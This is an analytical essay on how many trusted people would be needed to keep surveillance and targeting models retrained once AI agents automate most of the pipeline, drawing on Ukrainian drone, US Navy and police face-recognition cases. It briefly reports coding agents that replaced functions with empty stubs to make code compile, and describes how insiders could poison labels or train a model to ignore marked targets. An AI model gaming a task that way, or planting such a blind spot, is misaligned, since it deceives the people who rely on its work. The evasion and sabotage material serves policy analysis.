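# The smallest trusted team that could keep automated surveillance and targeting up to date

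## What has to be kept up to date, and by whom

Many governments use machine-learning models to find people and objects in images. A model picks out a face in images from a street camera, or a truck in images from a drone over a front line, and a police officer or soldier acts on the result. A *coercive perception system* combines cameras, drones or other sensors with a machine-learning model that interprets their output so that a state can identify, track, detain or strike people.

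Reuters journalists reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in Russia and found that security cameras and facial recognition had played a part in hundreds of arrests, according to The Signal's *The other AI* (2023). The authorities first used these tools against people who had joined anti-government demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they also started to intercept protesters before they could demonstrate. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, checkpoint cameras match the faces of Uyghurs to photographs that police took at mandatory "health checks", according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Democracies also run such systems and publish more about them, so much of the detail available to outsiders is about British police vans and Ukrainian drones.

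The models in these systems lose accuracy as the world changes and as people learn to fool them, so somebody has to repair them. The smallest number of people who could do this, once software automates most of the repairs, matters for politics as well as engineering because anyone who repairs a model could also break it.

### Training, drift and retraining

To train a model to find military trucks in drone footage, for instance, people first draw a box round each truck in a large number of images and attach the word "truck". The box and the word together are the *label*, the correct answer for that image. Training software then runs each image through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to the label. After many passes through the examples, the model also works well on new images, provided that they resemble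 the training images.

Designers of target-recognition models usually assume clean, well-labelled samples, a fixed list of target types, and new data that look like the old, according to a 2025 conference abstract from SPIE, a society for optical engineering. The abstract also lists what upsets those assumptions in practice, namely worn-out or replaced sensors, changing surroundings, and interference by adversaries.

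Gathering varied enough images in the first place is hard. In *NUDT4MSTAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled radar images of 40 types of vehicle, across five kinds of scene and many imaging conditions, because a shortage of large datasets had held back radar target recognition. Each vehicle needs many images because the same truck looks different on radar from another angle or against another background.

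*Drift* is the loss of accuracy that occurs when sensor data no longer resembles the training data. It can happen without an enemy trying to cause it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute based on dozens of interviews, describes a group of volunteers who later became the Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In 2022, as Russian columns drove along Ukrainian highways, the volunteers collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled the equipment in it and trained models to recognise it. When Russian forces retreated from the north, the models lost much of their use. This was partly because the cameras had fewer vehicles to film, which is not drift. But the team also had to switch to drone footage, in which angles, resolutions and the size of a vehicle in the frame all varied,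 and training on roadside pictures had prepared the models poorly for that variation.

Deliberate evasion adds to the drift. CSIS mentions the inflatable tanks and false artillery positions that both armies set out, and Russian crews have tried painting stripes on their trucks. Whatever its cause, drift is easy to overlook from a model's output alone, because a missed truck produces the same output as an empty field. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, a study prompted by the US Army Research Laboratory's interest in the problem, proposes a score for target objects such as tanks and humans that alerts users when drift has set in and supports retraining.

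*Retraining* means adjusting an existing model on new examples, using the same procedure as in training, so that it recognises what it has begun to miss. It is one step in a *pipeline*, a linked series of software steps that collects new sensor data, chooses what is worth labelling, labels it, retrains the model, tests the result and installs it.

The testing step decides whether anyone would notice a bad model. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of test images that does not overlap with its training data. If a model has trained on a certain Russian tank, the test images show that tank in other colours, under camouflage, in the bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. Without such a set, the team could not tell whether the model recognises the tank or has only memorised the training pictures.

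The last item is the *release*, meaning the decision to put a retrained model into use and the technical authority to do it. One example is Zvook, a Ukrainian air-defence network that listens for drones and missiles through microphones. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then upgrades the software on the acoustic stations remotely. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, and whoever can send out that upgrade can change what every station in it recognises.

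### A new face and a new truck

Some updates do not require retraining, and face matching is the clearest example. Developers train a face-matching model on a great many faces until it can turn any face into a set of measurements that is similar across photographs of the same person. The police supply the list of wanted people separately. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, explains that officers draw up a "watchlist" for each operation, the computer compares passers-by with it, and a threshold determines how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert.

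The BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* shows how little work it takes to add a person to a watchlist. Officers of London's Metropolitan Police had compiled a list of 16,000 names at about five o'clock that morning, and for a demonstration they had added a photograph of the BBC's correspondent, Sonja Jessup. Their handsets bleeped before she reached the police van, with a similarity score of 0.7, above the cut-off of 0.64. The article doesn't describe anyone retraining the system. Adding people is a routine task for police staff, and the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), the official guidance for British forces, treats it that way. Staff should load the images no more than 24 hours before a deployment, and an authorising officer should approve the criteria for including them.

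Adding a new vehicle takes more work than adding a new face. Until recently, according to *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, from the American engineering laboratory Draper, making a system look for a different target meant collecting more data, repeating the whole pipeline and installing a new model. Draper researchers Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024) say in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* that retraining a whole model takes days or weeks, even on powerful computing clusters. A face matcher compares one picture with another, whereas a conventional target recogniser sorts a picture into one of a fixed set of types determined by its training. If a new armoured vehicle is not in the set, or if a disguise makes an old one look like something else, people have to gather examples and train the model again.

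Palladino and colleagues also built the main exception to this. Their system uses a model already trained to connect pictures with language, so a user without technical training can specify a new target just before a flight, with a few phrases or pictures, without retraining it. They tested it on 410 pieces of unexploded ordnance scattered over 21 runway layouts. Its average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none, was 0.69. That is impressive for objects the model had not been trained on.

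Accuracy varied widely around that average. The system correctly identified one small bomb, which the team had described as silver and like a baseball, 95% of the time, but the 155-millimetre artillery shell only 28% of the time. The description of the shell (roughly, bullet-shaped and olive to brown) fitted several other munitions equally well.

This matters for camouflage, which removes the features that a user could describe. The test was also easy, because the drone flew eight to ten metres above a flat and otherwise empty airstrip. However, the system's model was among the best of its kind in early 2024, and Draper designed the system so that engineers can swap in a newer one, so current versions probably do better. The runway evidence does not show that describing a target in words is reliable against an enemy who is trying to hide. If it became reliable, much of today's retraining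 would be replaced by work like that which police staff do with a watchlist, and the specialists who still mattered would be those who maintain the underlying general model.

Face matching also drifts. When people began to wear masks in 2020, NIST, the American standards institute, added digital masks to photographs and tested 89 commercial algorithms that predated the pandemic. Even the best had error rates between 5% and 50% when they compared a masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person. A newer photograph on the watchlist would not have fixed this, because the problem was how the models measured a half-covered face. In a follow-up, NIST found that some developers' newer algorithms made as few as a tenth of the errors of their predecessors. Ngan, who reported those results for the institute, did not know which algorithms had been designed for masks, but took the results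 as evidence that a number of developers had adapted theirs. So police can add a name without the developers' help, but they need the developers when faces in general start to look different. A target-recognition system needs its specialists far more often, since every new vehicle or method of concealment can require them to go through the pipeline again.

### Why it matters who does the repairs

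Rulers have always needed many people to enforce their orders. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed" (reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). She argued that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture depends on secret police and their informers, and that only robot soldiers could change that.

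Some of the people a ruler depends on can fail the ruler for selfish reasons. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, expects a dictator's subordinates to shirk, steal, lie, leak or conspire. Others can fail the ruler on principle, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, counts officials who drag their feet, leak and refuse to cooperate among the long-standing protectors of democracy.

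Automation threatens this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for human support altogether. But machines need maintenance, and if they take over surveillance and then strikes, the people who maintain them may be among the last still able to refuse. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call such engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who installed and deposed Roman emperors.

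The people who maintain these systems matter more as more steps are automated, but at present some steps still need a person. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) stresses that a regime with excellent cameras still relies on people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. In London, an officer still has to walk over after a match appears on a handset. In Ukraine, humans still decided whether to strike at the time of the CSIS interviews. As long as such steps need people, engineers who refuse to maintain the systems are one of several obstacles to a ruler.

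### Who belongs to the trusted team

The *trusted team* is the people who could use the retraining process to disable, degrade or redirect a coercive perception system, and whom the ruler therefore has to rely on. It is much smaller than the whole workforce around the system, so counting everyone would greatly overstate its size.

Operators use the model's output but don't retrain the model, so they are not members of the trusted team, though they are the easiest group to mistake for members. They include the staff who compile a watchlist in London and the Ukrainians who watch drone streams and log tanks on a digital map. An operator could sabotage the system by leaving a name off the list or raising the threshold so that wanted people walk past unnoticed, but a suspicious superior can read the list and look up the setting. A count of the trusted team therefore leaves out some people who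 could do harm.

The police and soldiers who act on the output fall outside it too. They can decline to make the arrest or fire the weapon, which is the old check on rulers, but they cannot alter what the model recognises. Much the same goes for the workers who look after cameras, servers and data centres. A technician can cut the power, and everyone will notice the outage. Quietly making a model blind to one kind of vehicle takes a different sort of access. (Job titles can mislead here. A server administrator who is able to replace the installed model with another file holds the power of release in practice, and belongs to the team.)

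Suppliers are harder to place. Their staff belong to the trusted team if they have access to the model, whoever employs them. London's police use algorithms developed by NEC, a Japanese technology company, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Nearly all of NEC's employees have no influence over what happens on a London street, but those who can change the algorithm and deliver the new version do, so they would count. The Avengers team lets vetted outside developers train models on selected parts of its data within a protected environment. A firm that trains the model inside a drone has people on the trusted team, while a firm that only sells the ministry propellers does not.

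Whether the people who write the labels must belong to the trusted team depends on how others check their work. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not have enough staff for the labelling, so volunteers and private companies helped. Enough false labels could train a model to ignore a certain truck. If the separate test images include that truck and an honest person reads the scores, someone will probably discover the sabotage before the release. The team therefore has to include the person who chooses the test images, but not the labellers whose work is checked in this way.

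Once the boundary is set, an outside analyst has to answer three questions, each of which depends on the one before. The first is how many people the team would need if AI agents did most of the retraining. AI agents are AI systems that carry out many-step work, such as writing and running training code, with little supervision. The second question is how thoroughly a ruler could vet a group of that size for loyalty. The third is how much of a check on the ruler the team would then be. The team's size alone doesn't answer the third question, because a ruler who vets well will pick the people least likely to refuse.

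## How often the models must be retrained

A trusted team's workload depends on how often its models need retraining. The length of one cycle, from gathering new examples to installing the repaired model, limits how often the team can retrain. A team that needs six days for a cycle can complete about 60 a year on one model. Military officials and software companies often publish how fast they can retrain, but it is much harder to find out how many times a year they do. An outside analyst has to infer that from how fast conditions change where the sensors operate.

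### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns over their dark green paint began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two designs, zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls, which both extended over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then sending drones against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The operator of one of these drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly picks an object that software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. An operator who oversees several drones at once could easily miss a truck that the software has not flagged.

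Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained to RFE/RL why paint can have this effect. During training, a model learns to connect the label "truck" with colours, patterns, textures and gradients in the pictures. If nearly all the Russian trucks in those pictures are forest green, and many carry the letter Z, the model comes to rely partly on the green and the Z. Stripes remove some of those cues and add sharp edges where the training pictures had none. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, called the painted trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the training images. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this dependence on very specific features "brittleness".

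A model with looser criteria for what counts as a truck would be harder to fool, but it would also mistake more other vehicles for trucks. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to detect school buses as well. The drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use, so Ukraine has good reason to keep its models strict. An army that cared less about killing civilians could loosen its models and might not have to retrain them so often.

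Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the disguise, whereas the model would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and the model would need retraining again. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, said Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but had "no comment on the specifics". The spokesman did not say how long the Ukrainians took to retrain, which is the figure an analyst would most like to have.

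Newdick recorded both the swirls and the zebra stripes on 1 June, within days of the first pictures, so the two designs may come from different workshops, although RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a second generation of paint that followed the stripes. The trucks are good evidence that a cheap change can force retraining, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

The race may also be slower than Humphreys's description implies. Newdick points out that the paint may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) likewise thought the paint's effect depended largely on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras. The stripes also carry a risk for the Russians. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so once developers have retrained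 a model to look for stripes, a striped truck is easier to identify as Russian than a green one.

Developers may not have to wait for thousands of new photographs. They could draw stripes onto old pictures of trucks, much as NIST drew masks onto its photographs of faces. If they drew enough different patterns, the model might learn to ignore paint and rely on shape, and one retraining cycle would then cover many similar disguises. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited variety of patterns. Newdick also cites a warning from Schuyler Moore, a former chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend a lot of time on such a problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

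A made-up example shows why the length of the retraining cycle matters. Suppose the Russians repaint every truck every 30 days, and a model trained on the old paint misses all the repainted trucks. A team that takes six days to retrain its model would miss the trucks for six days out of every 30, or a fifth of the time. A team that takes six months would always miss them, because the trucks would be repainted about six times before each new model was ready.

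### Why small models shorten the cycle

CSIS found that Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets instead of building one large model that recognises everything. They do this mainly because the model has to run on a small, inexpensive chip aboard the drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reported that Ukraine was also short of computing power and people with AI experience. Those shortages would also have pushed developers towards small models.

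The Avengers team had another reason, having found that several specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive one. The team and its outside partners therefore build separate models for different kinds of data, such as satellite images or footage from a particular drone. They filter a large common dataset to get the examples each model needs.

This saves time at almost every step. People have fewer images to collect and label, and training finishes sooner. Adjusting a large model to recognise striped trucks may make it worse at recognising artillery, so the team has to test everything again. A model that handles one camera and a few types of target needs a much shorter test, and its file is small enough to install quickly.

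The thousands of striped trucks that Humphreys had in mind would make a small dataset compared with the 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's training platform. But even a small dataset takes time to collect. Zvook, for example, needs a week of recordings for each new drone.

The disadvantage of small models is that there are many of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. If a new paint scheme defeats ten models, developers can retrain all ten on the same labelled pictures, but somebody still has to test and release each repaired model. Anyone counting cycles per year therefore has to specify whether the count is for one model or a whole force.

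### From six months to about a week in the US Navy

The best-documented change in the length of the retraining cycle comes from Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which keeps the US Navy's mine-detection models up to date. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, and the models separate explosives from harmless objects such as fish traps. Officials of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the models need frequent retraining because seabeds differ and adversaries change their tactics. A mine on sand looks different from a mine among rocks or debris, and the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii.

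Major Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps officer who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that the time to deploy updated models had dropped from six months to less than a week. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz reported DIU's figure of a 97 percent cut in update time during an exercise in the autumn of 2023. In that exercise, the Navy gathered sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats, and returned them to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the update times as six months before and a few days after. The official figures are consistent, since cutting 180 days by 97 percent leaves between five and six days.

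The companies' figures are less consistent, mostly because some are for retraining and others are for deployment. Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco company that supplies the project's central software platform, reports in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to deploy to the underwater drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said that the Navy could be ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". His year matches the retraining figure, while Ksiazek's six months referred to deployment.

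It does not explain all of it. Latent AI, another supplier to the project, says retraining and updating together used to take up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with 12 months for retraining alone. The old cycle may have taken anywhere from six months to a year and a half. Officials and suppliers all put the new cycle at about a week. If Domino's two six-day steps run one after the other, a full cycle takes 12 days, although the company also refers to a single "6 day cycle". All these figures come from people who ran the project or sold software to it, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment in 2026.

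Much of the time saved came from faster installation rather than training. Bloomberg reported that crews used to take the drones out of the water to install a new model, but can now send it remotely when a drone surfaces. According to Domino, software updates previously had to wait for hardware maintenance. A network of street cameras with a permanent data connection would not have had this delay, so the same thirtyfold improvement is unlikely there.

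The Navy has paid more and more for this speed. DIU's contracts with five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million in 2024, and *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reported the next award. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026) reported that the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, when there were Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The software also lets the Navy monitor its models' performance in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

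Even a navy that can retrain its models in a week would need to do so only in bursts, when its drones move to new waters or an enemy lays a new kind of mine, and there might be quiet months in between. Robinson's example was a fleet of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that suddenly has to work in the Strait of Hormuz. The 2023 exercise showed that the Navy could go through the process quickly once. Doing so fifty times a year would be much harder, particularly for the people who have to approve each release.

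### Faces change more slowly

The arrival of masks in 2020 is a useful example of slow change because it has a clear starting date. NIST first tested pre-pandemic algorithms, then published a report on 30 November that added 65 algorithms developers had submitted since mid-March. The newer algorithms had a median rate of missed matches around 25 percent lower, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, but some still failed on 10 to 40 percent of masked faces. NIST also found that a few algorithms performed well with any combination of masked and unmasked faces.

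So eight and a half months were enough for the best developers but not for others. This is an upper limit on how long the best ones took, since it includes NIST's testing time. The results also show that one round of development can handle a whole class of changes. A matcher that copes with masks in general does not need retraining for each new mask.

NIST continued the mask tests for years afterwards. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, which sells face-recognition software, comments on results from December 2023. The 2020 error rates come from software that is now six years old. They are evidence of how fast developers responded to a shock, but they are too old to use for estimating how well today's matchers handle masks.

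Ageing puts less pressure on the developers. As a wanted person ages, the model can still measure the face, but the old photograph becomes a worse match. Police can often solve this by adding a more recent photograph, for instance from a new passport. Retraining could make a matcher better at matching old photographs, but it would rarely be urgent, because faces change slowly.

People who want to hide could create retraining work much faster. Almost everyone who wore a mask in 2020 did so to avoid infection, and had no reason to look for the masks that caused the most recognition errors. NIST found more errors with wide masks than with round ones, and generally more with red and black masks than with other colours. Protesters could exploit such differences by sharing what worked, then switch to something else when the police adapted. A disguise that only a few people use may not be worth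 retraining for, but the state would have to respond when a successful one spread. That might happen a few times a year, or far more often during a long period of unrest.

### Plausible rates

The ranges below are assumptions about one model, based on the measurements in the third column. The upper limit of 50 assumes retraining about once a week all year. Vehicle recognition here means recognition in a war, where the other side has a strong reason to change how its vehicles look. A police system that reads ordinary traffic would need retraining about as rarely as a face matcher.

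| System | Assumed cycles a year | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching, with people who are not hiding | 1–2 | Some developers improved markedly on masked faces within eight and a half months in 2020 (NIST) | Shocks like the pandemic are rare, and developers otherwise release one or two improved models a year |
| Vehicle recognition in a war | 12–50 | A cycle takes about a week for naval mines (DIU and Domino), and gathering data on a new drone's sound also takes about a week (CSIS) | These times carry over to vehicles, and new vehicles, disguises or surroundings require an update every week to every month |
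| Recognition of people who are actively evading | 4–50 | No direct measurement; the masks in NIST's tests were not chosen to defeat cameras | An effective new disguise spreads at least once every three months, and the state can retrain within a week |

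## Which retraining jobs still need people

A six-day retraining cycle could occupy two people or two hundred, depending on how much of the work software can do. The cycle has eight jobs: noticing that the model is failing, gathering new examples, labelling them, training, testing, release, installation, and upkeep of the pipeline. Labelling has employed the most people, but a single labeller can usually do little harm. Approving a release may take one person an hour, and that person could blind every drone that receives the new model. An analyst therefore has to estimate each job's hours and its need for trust separately.

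### Noticing failures and gathering examples

Brower-Sinning's *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* described how data scientists retrained models by hand in 2021. They compared the new data with the old, worked out where the model did badly and how serious its misses were, and chose examples for retraining before building and testing a new model. The analysis took up much of their time, so Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was writing software to do it. Automated pipelines at the time fitted the old model to the new data without any information about why it had got worse, which risked new errors.

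AI agents can probably do most of that analysis now, since it is mostly writing code to compare datasets and reading the results. Finding out what the model missed is harder. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that an automated system detects 70% of all enemy targets in drone video. Calculating that figure requires another way of finding the targets it missed, such as people who watch a sample of the footage, or soldiers who report a truck that the drone flew past.

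The people who report what the model misses need little trust as long as there are many of them, because a soldier who keeps quiet about a missed truck can't stop others from reporting it. But an official who receives all the reports and could suppress them would belong to the trusted team, because the model might keep missing the same targets for weeks if the reports were suppressed.

In a war, new training examples arrive constantly. Most of the Ukrainian ministry's training pictures come from DELTA, the armed forces' combat information system, and the detection software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Software can also pick out the useful pictures. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, used software to search a large pool of pictures for those on which the model's current version did badly.

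People still search for images of rare objects. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Ukrainian volunteers combed social media apps such as Telegram for photographs and videos of Russian vehicles. This job needs little trust, because a volunteer who sent in a misleading photograph would be one of many, and somebody would still have to label it.

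### Who draws the boxes

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. Officials called it the US government's largest project of this kind, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Among other uses, the labels train the Maven program's models, which detect and track objects in surveillance pictures. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that opened in 2020, won the contract. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* says it runs for three years, with an option for four more.

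If NGA spent the full $708 million evenly, it would pay about $101 million a year. That would fund roughly 1,000 labellers with security clearances, assuming each costs $100,000 a year including overheads. The true number is probably well below that, since the $708 million is a ceiling and some of it will go on software.

Two Russian face-recognition companies, NTechLab and Tevian, had strangers abroad label footage or send in photographs for their image collections. Both companies had contracts to supply Moscow's street surveillance. *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024), from the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism, traced the tasks to Toloka, an online platform that then belonged to the Russian technology company Yandex, and found that people in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done them since 2019. NTechLab offered $0.50 for five photographs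 from people of certain ethnicities, probably because face recognition tends to work worse on faces that aren't white.

In one task, workers drew rectangles around human bodies in pictures from a gym's security camera, which apparently showed a dance class for young girls. In another, they identified what a man was doing as he walked past a camera. Toloka showed workers the client's name but told them little about the purpose. One worker in India, whom TBIJ calls Santosh, was concerned to learn that the work might have helped political surveillance. Santosh thought the work would be good if it helped the government but would harm society if the companies used it for a bad purpose.

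So a state can get its labelling done by large numbers of unvetted workers who don't know what the labels are for and are therefore unlikely to refuse on principle. A single worker can't easily sabotage a model either, because a company can give the same picture to several workers and throw out any answer that differs from the rest.

Enabled Intelligence specialises in sensitive and classified material, so its labellers need vetting, but mainly to prevent leaks. A labeller who leaked the list of vehicles that Maven's models detect would help an enemy to hide, but would not gain control over the models.

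### Sharing labels

A team can also avoid much of the labelling by using pictures others have labelled. The Ukrainian ministry opened its Avengers Labs platform to defence companies on terms the government adopted in March 2026. The ministry thinks a private company would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of similar size and quality. It checks applicants for sanctions, business in Russia, and owners or managers with Russian ties. Partner countries can join too, and a deal the UK government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* gives Britain access.

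Breaking Defense reported that the volunteers who help with the labelling must follow government standards for tags and categories. A company with five engineers can therefore train on the work of many people. This gives the officials who run the collection unusual power. If they wrongly relabelled one type of vehicle throughout it, they could damage the models of every company that relied on those pictures, although a company with its own test images might notice.

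Enabled Intelligence sells something similar. In June 2026 it was offering more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. Ready-made labels are most useful for building a first model. They won't cover a paint scheme that appeared last week, so somebody still has to label the new examples.

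### How well software can label

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, tried to do without any human labels. They used four well-known image datasets containing about 3.4 million objects. They estimated that people would need 6,703 hours to label everything at seven seconds a box, and that an inexpensive labelling service would charge $124,092. An off-the-shelf vision-language model, which finds objects from a written description, labelled the same images in 1.27 hours on one rented processor for $1.18.

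They then trained small detection models on the automatic labels and compared them with models trained on human labels. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with deductions for missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. On ordinary web pictures, one model scored 0.77 with automatic labels and 0.82 with human labels, which is a small loss given the large saving.

The gap was much wider on pictures taken from moving cars, where automatic labels scored 0.30 and human labels 0.43. For motorcycles, the best automatic labels scored 0.04 and human labels 0.32. With some settings, the labelling software marked no motorcycles. Griffin and colleagues think this was because the software had seen few pictures from a driver's viewpoint, and that more descriptive instructions could probably have fixed the missing labels. Most of them work for Voxel51, a company that makes tools for managing such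 data, so they have an interest in good results. The poor results on driving footage are more relevant here, because both the object and the viewpoint are also unusual when a drone films a camouflaged truck.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared a conventional detector trained on labelled pictures with general models from Google and OpenAI that had no such training. On everyday objects, the conventional detector was right 91.2% of the time, and the general models 68.5% and 71.3%. On rare equipment, such as underwater inspection robots, the general models were right 25–40% of the time, though this range is rough because the test used just 100 pictures. The conventional detector scored zero on products it had not been trained to find.

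In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2025) tested how well large models recognise military vehicles. A detector found anything that looked like a vehicle, and a large model then named it. The best models of 2024 named up to 74% of the vehicles correctly at one kilometre and 73% at two, but no more than 36% at three to five kilometres. In simulated rain, one of them mistook a tank for a boat, citing its "curved hull" and the water around it. The researchers suggest using large models to teach small ones about new objects, since the large ones are too slow to use in real time.

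Newer models are much better than those in all three studies, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between common and rare objects will probably last longer, because nobody's training data includes a vehicle that first appeared this month. If the labelling model also fails to recognise a striped truck, it will leave it unlabelled, and the small model will learn from thousands of pictures to ignore it.

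*SAM 3* is a better guide to how people and software can share the work. At first, people checked every outline the software proposed, deciding whether it was good and then whether every object that matched the phrase had one. This produced 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. The developers then trained a language model on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines so it could do the checking, which roughly doubled the output. People then concentrated on the hardest cases, and the next phase added 122 million pairs.

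On unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the checking software could judge the quality of an outline without extra training, but it needed some human guidance to judge whether an object had been missed. Missing the object is the most worrying mistake with a disguised truck. A small amount of human labelling helped considerably. On a collection of specialised subjects, *SAM 3* scored 15 out of 100 with no examples and 37 after training on ten. On its main benchmark, which covers a much wider range of things, it reached 74% of estimated human performance.

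Labelling the pictures for a single update takes little work, even by hand. If a new paint scheme required 5,000 pictures with two trucks in each, one person taking seven seconds to draw each box could finish all 10,000 boxes in about 19 hours. This would cost $360 at the price Griffin and colleagues used, or $3,600 at Al-Hamadani's, which includes quality control and fees. Labelling has needed large numbers of people because organisations were building large datasets from scratch, for many sensors and types of target. A team that already has such a dataset could manage with a few people who know the vehicles well.

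Sequoia's contractor, Enabled Intelligence, is also automating. ExecutiveBiz reported that it had brought in Seekr to build AI agents for labelling and quality checks, while keeping its standard of 95% accuracy. This will reduce the number of labellers but may increase the need for trust. Whoever writes the instructions for a model that does all the labelling could make it skip a certain vehicle in every picture, while one saboteur among a thousand labellers would make little difference.

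### Training, and what AI agents can do

Training needs few people. For a model that recognises 100 types of object, Al-Hamadani budgets $10,800 for labels but only $316 for training, of which $300 pays an engineer to adjust and check the settings and the rest rents a processor for eight hours. Large companies have also shortened the steps that follow. SenseTime (2026), a Chinese AI company, says it now takes one week to go from validating a model to deploying it on a large scale, although this figure comes from its own financial results and refers to its big general-purpose models.

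AI agents can do much of the engineer's part. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time, and they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but users can run the result.) At one point, when the agents were told to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed and changed their instructions.

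Adding a new target is harder to check than a code translation like Bun's. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and the new version had to pass the same ones as the old. Even so, 19 known faults got through. A team that adds a striped truck to a model has no old version that gives the right answers. The agents could write all the code in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to establish that the thing in the picture is a Russian supply truck, find other pictures to test on, and decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

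The people who direct the agents need to be trusted, because someone with control over training could teach a model to ignore any truck that carries a particular mark. If no test image showed the mark, the model would pass every test.

### Testing, release and installation

Software can test a model on thousands of images and report the scores within minutes, but people are needed to supply the correct answers, especially for new or rare things. *SAM 3* automated most of its labelling but had three people label every item in its main benchmark. Al-Hamadani brought in two specialists to mark the rare equipment.

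People also have to decide what counts as a target. An order to find military trucks doesn't settle whether a civilian van full of soldiers counts as one. Somebody at NTechLab must have written the list of actions that Toloka's workers chose from when they described the man walking past the camera. A ruler could make such decisions personally, but would probably leave most of them to whoever writes the labelling instructions. That person could change what the system looks for by widening a definition, and the test would not reveal the change if the test images were labelled using the same definition.

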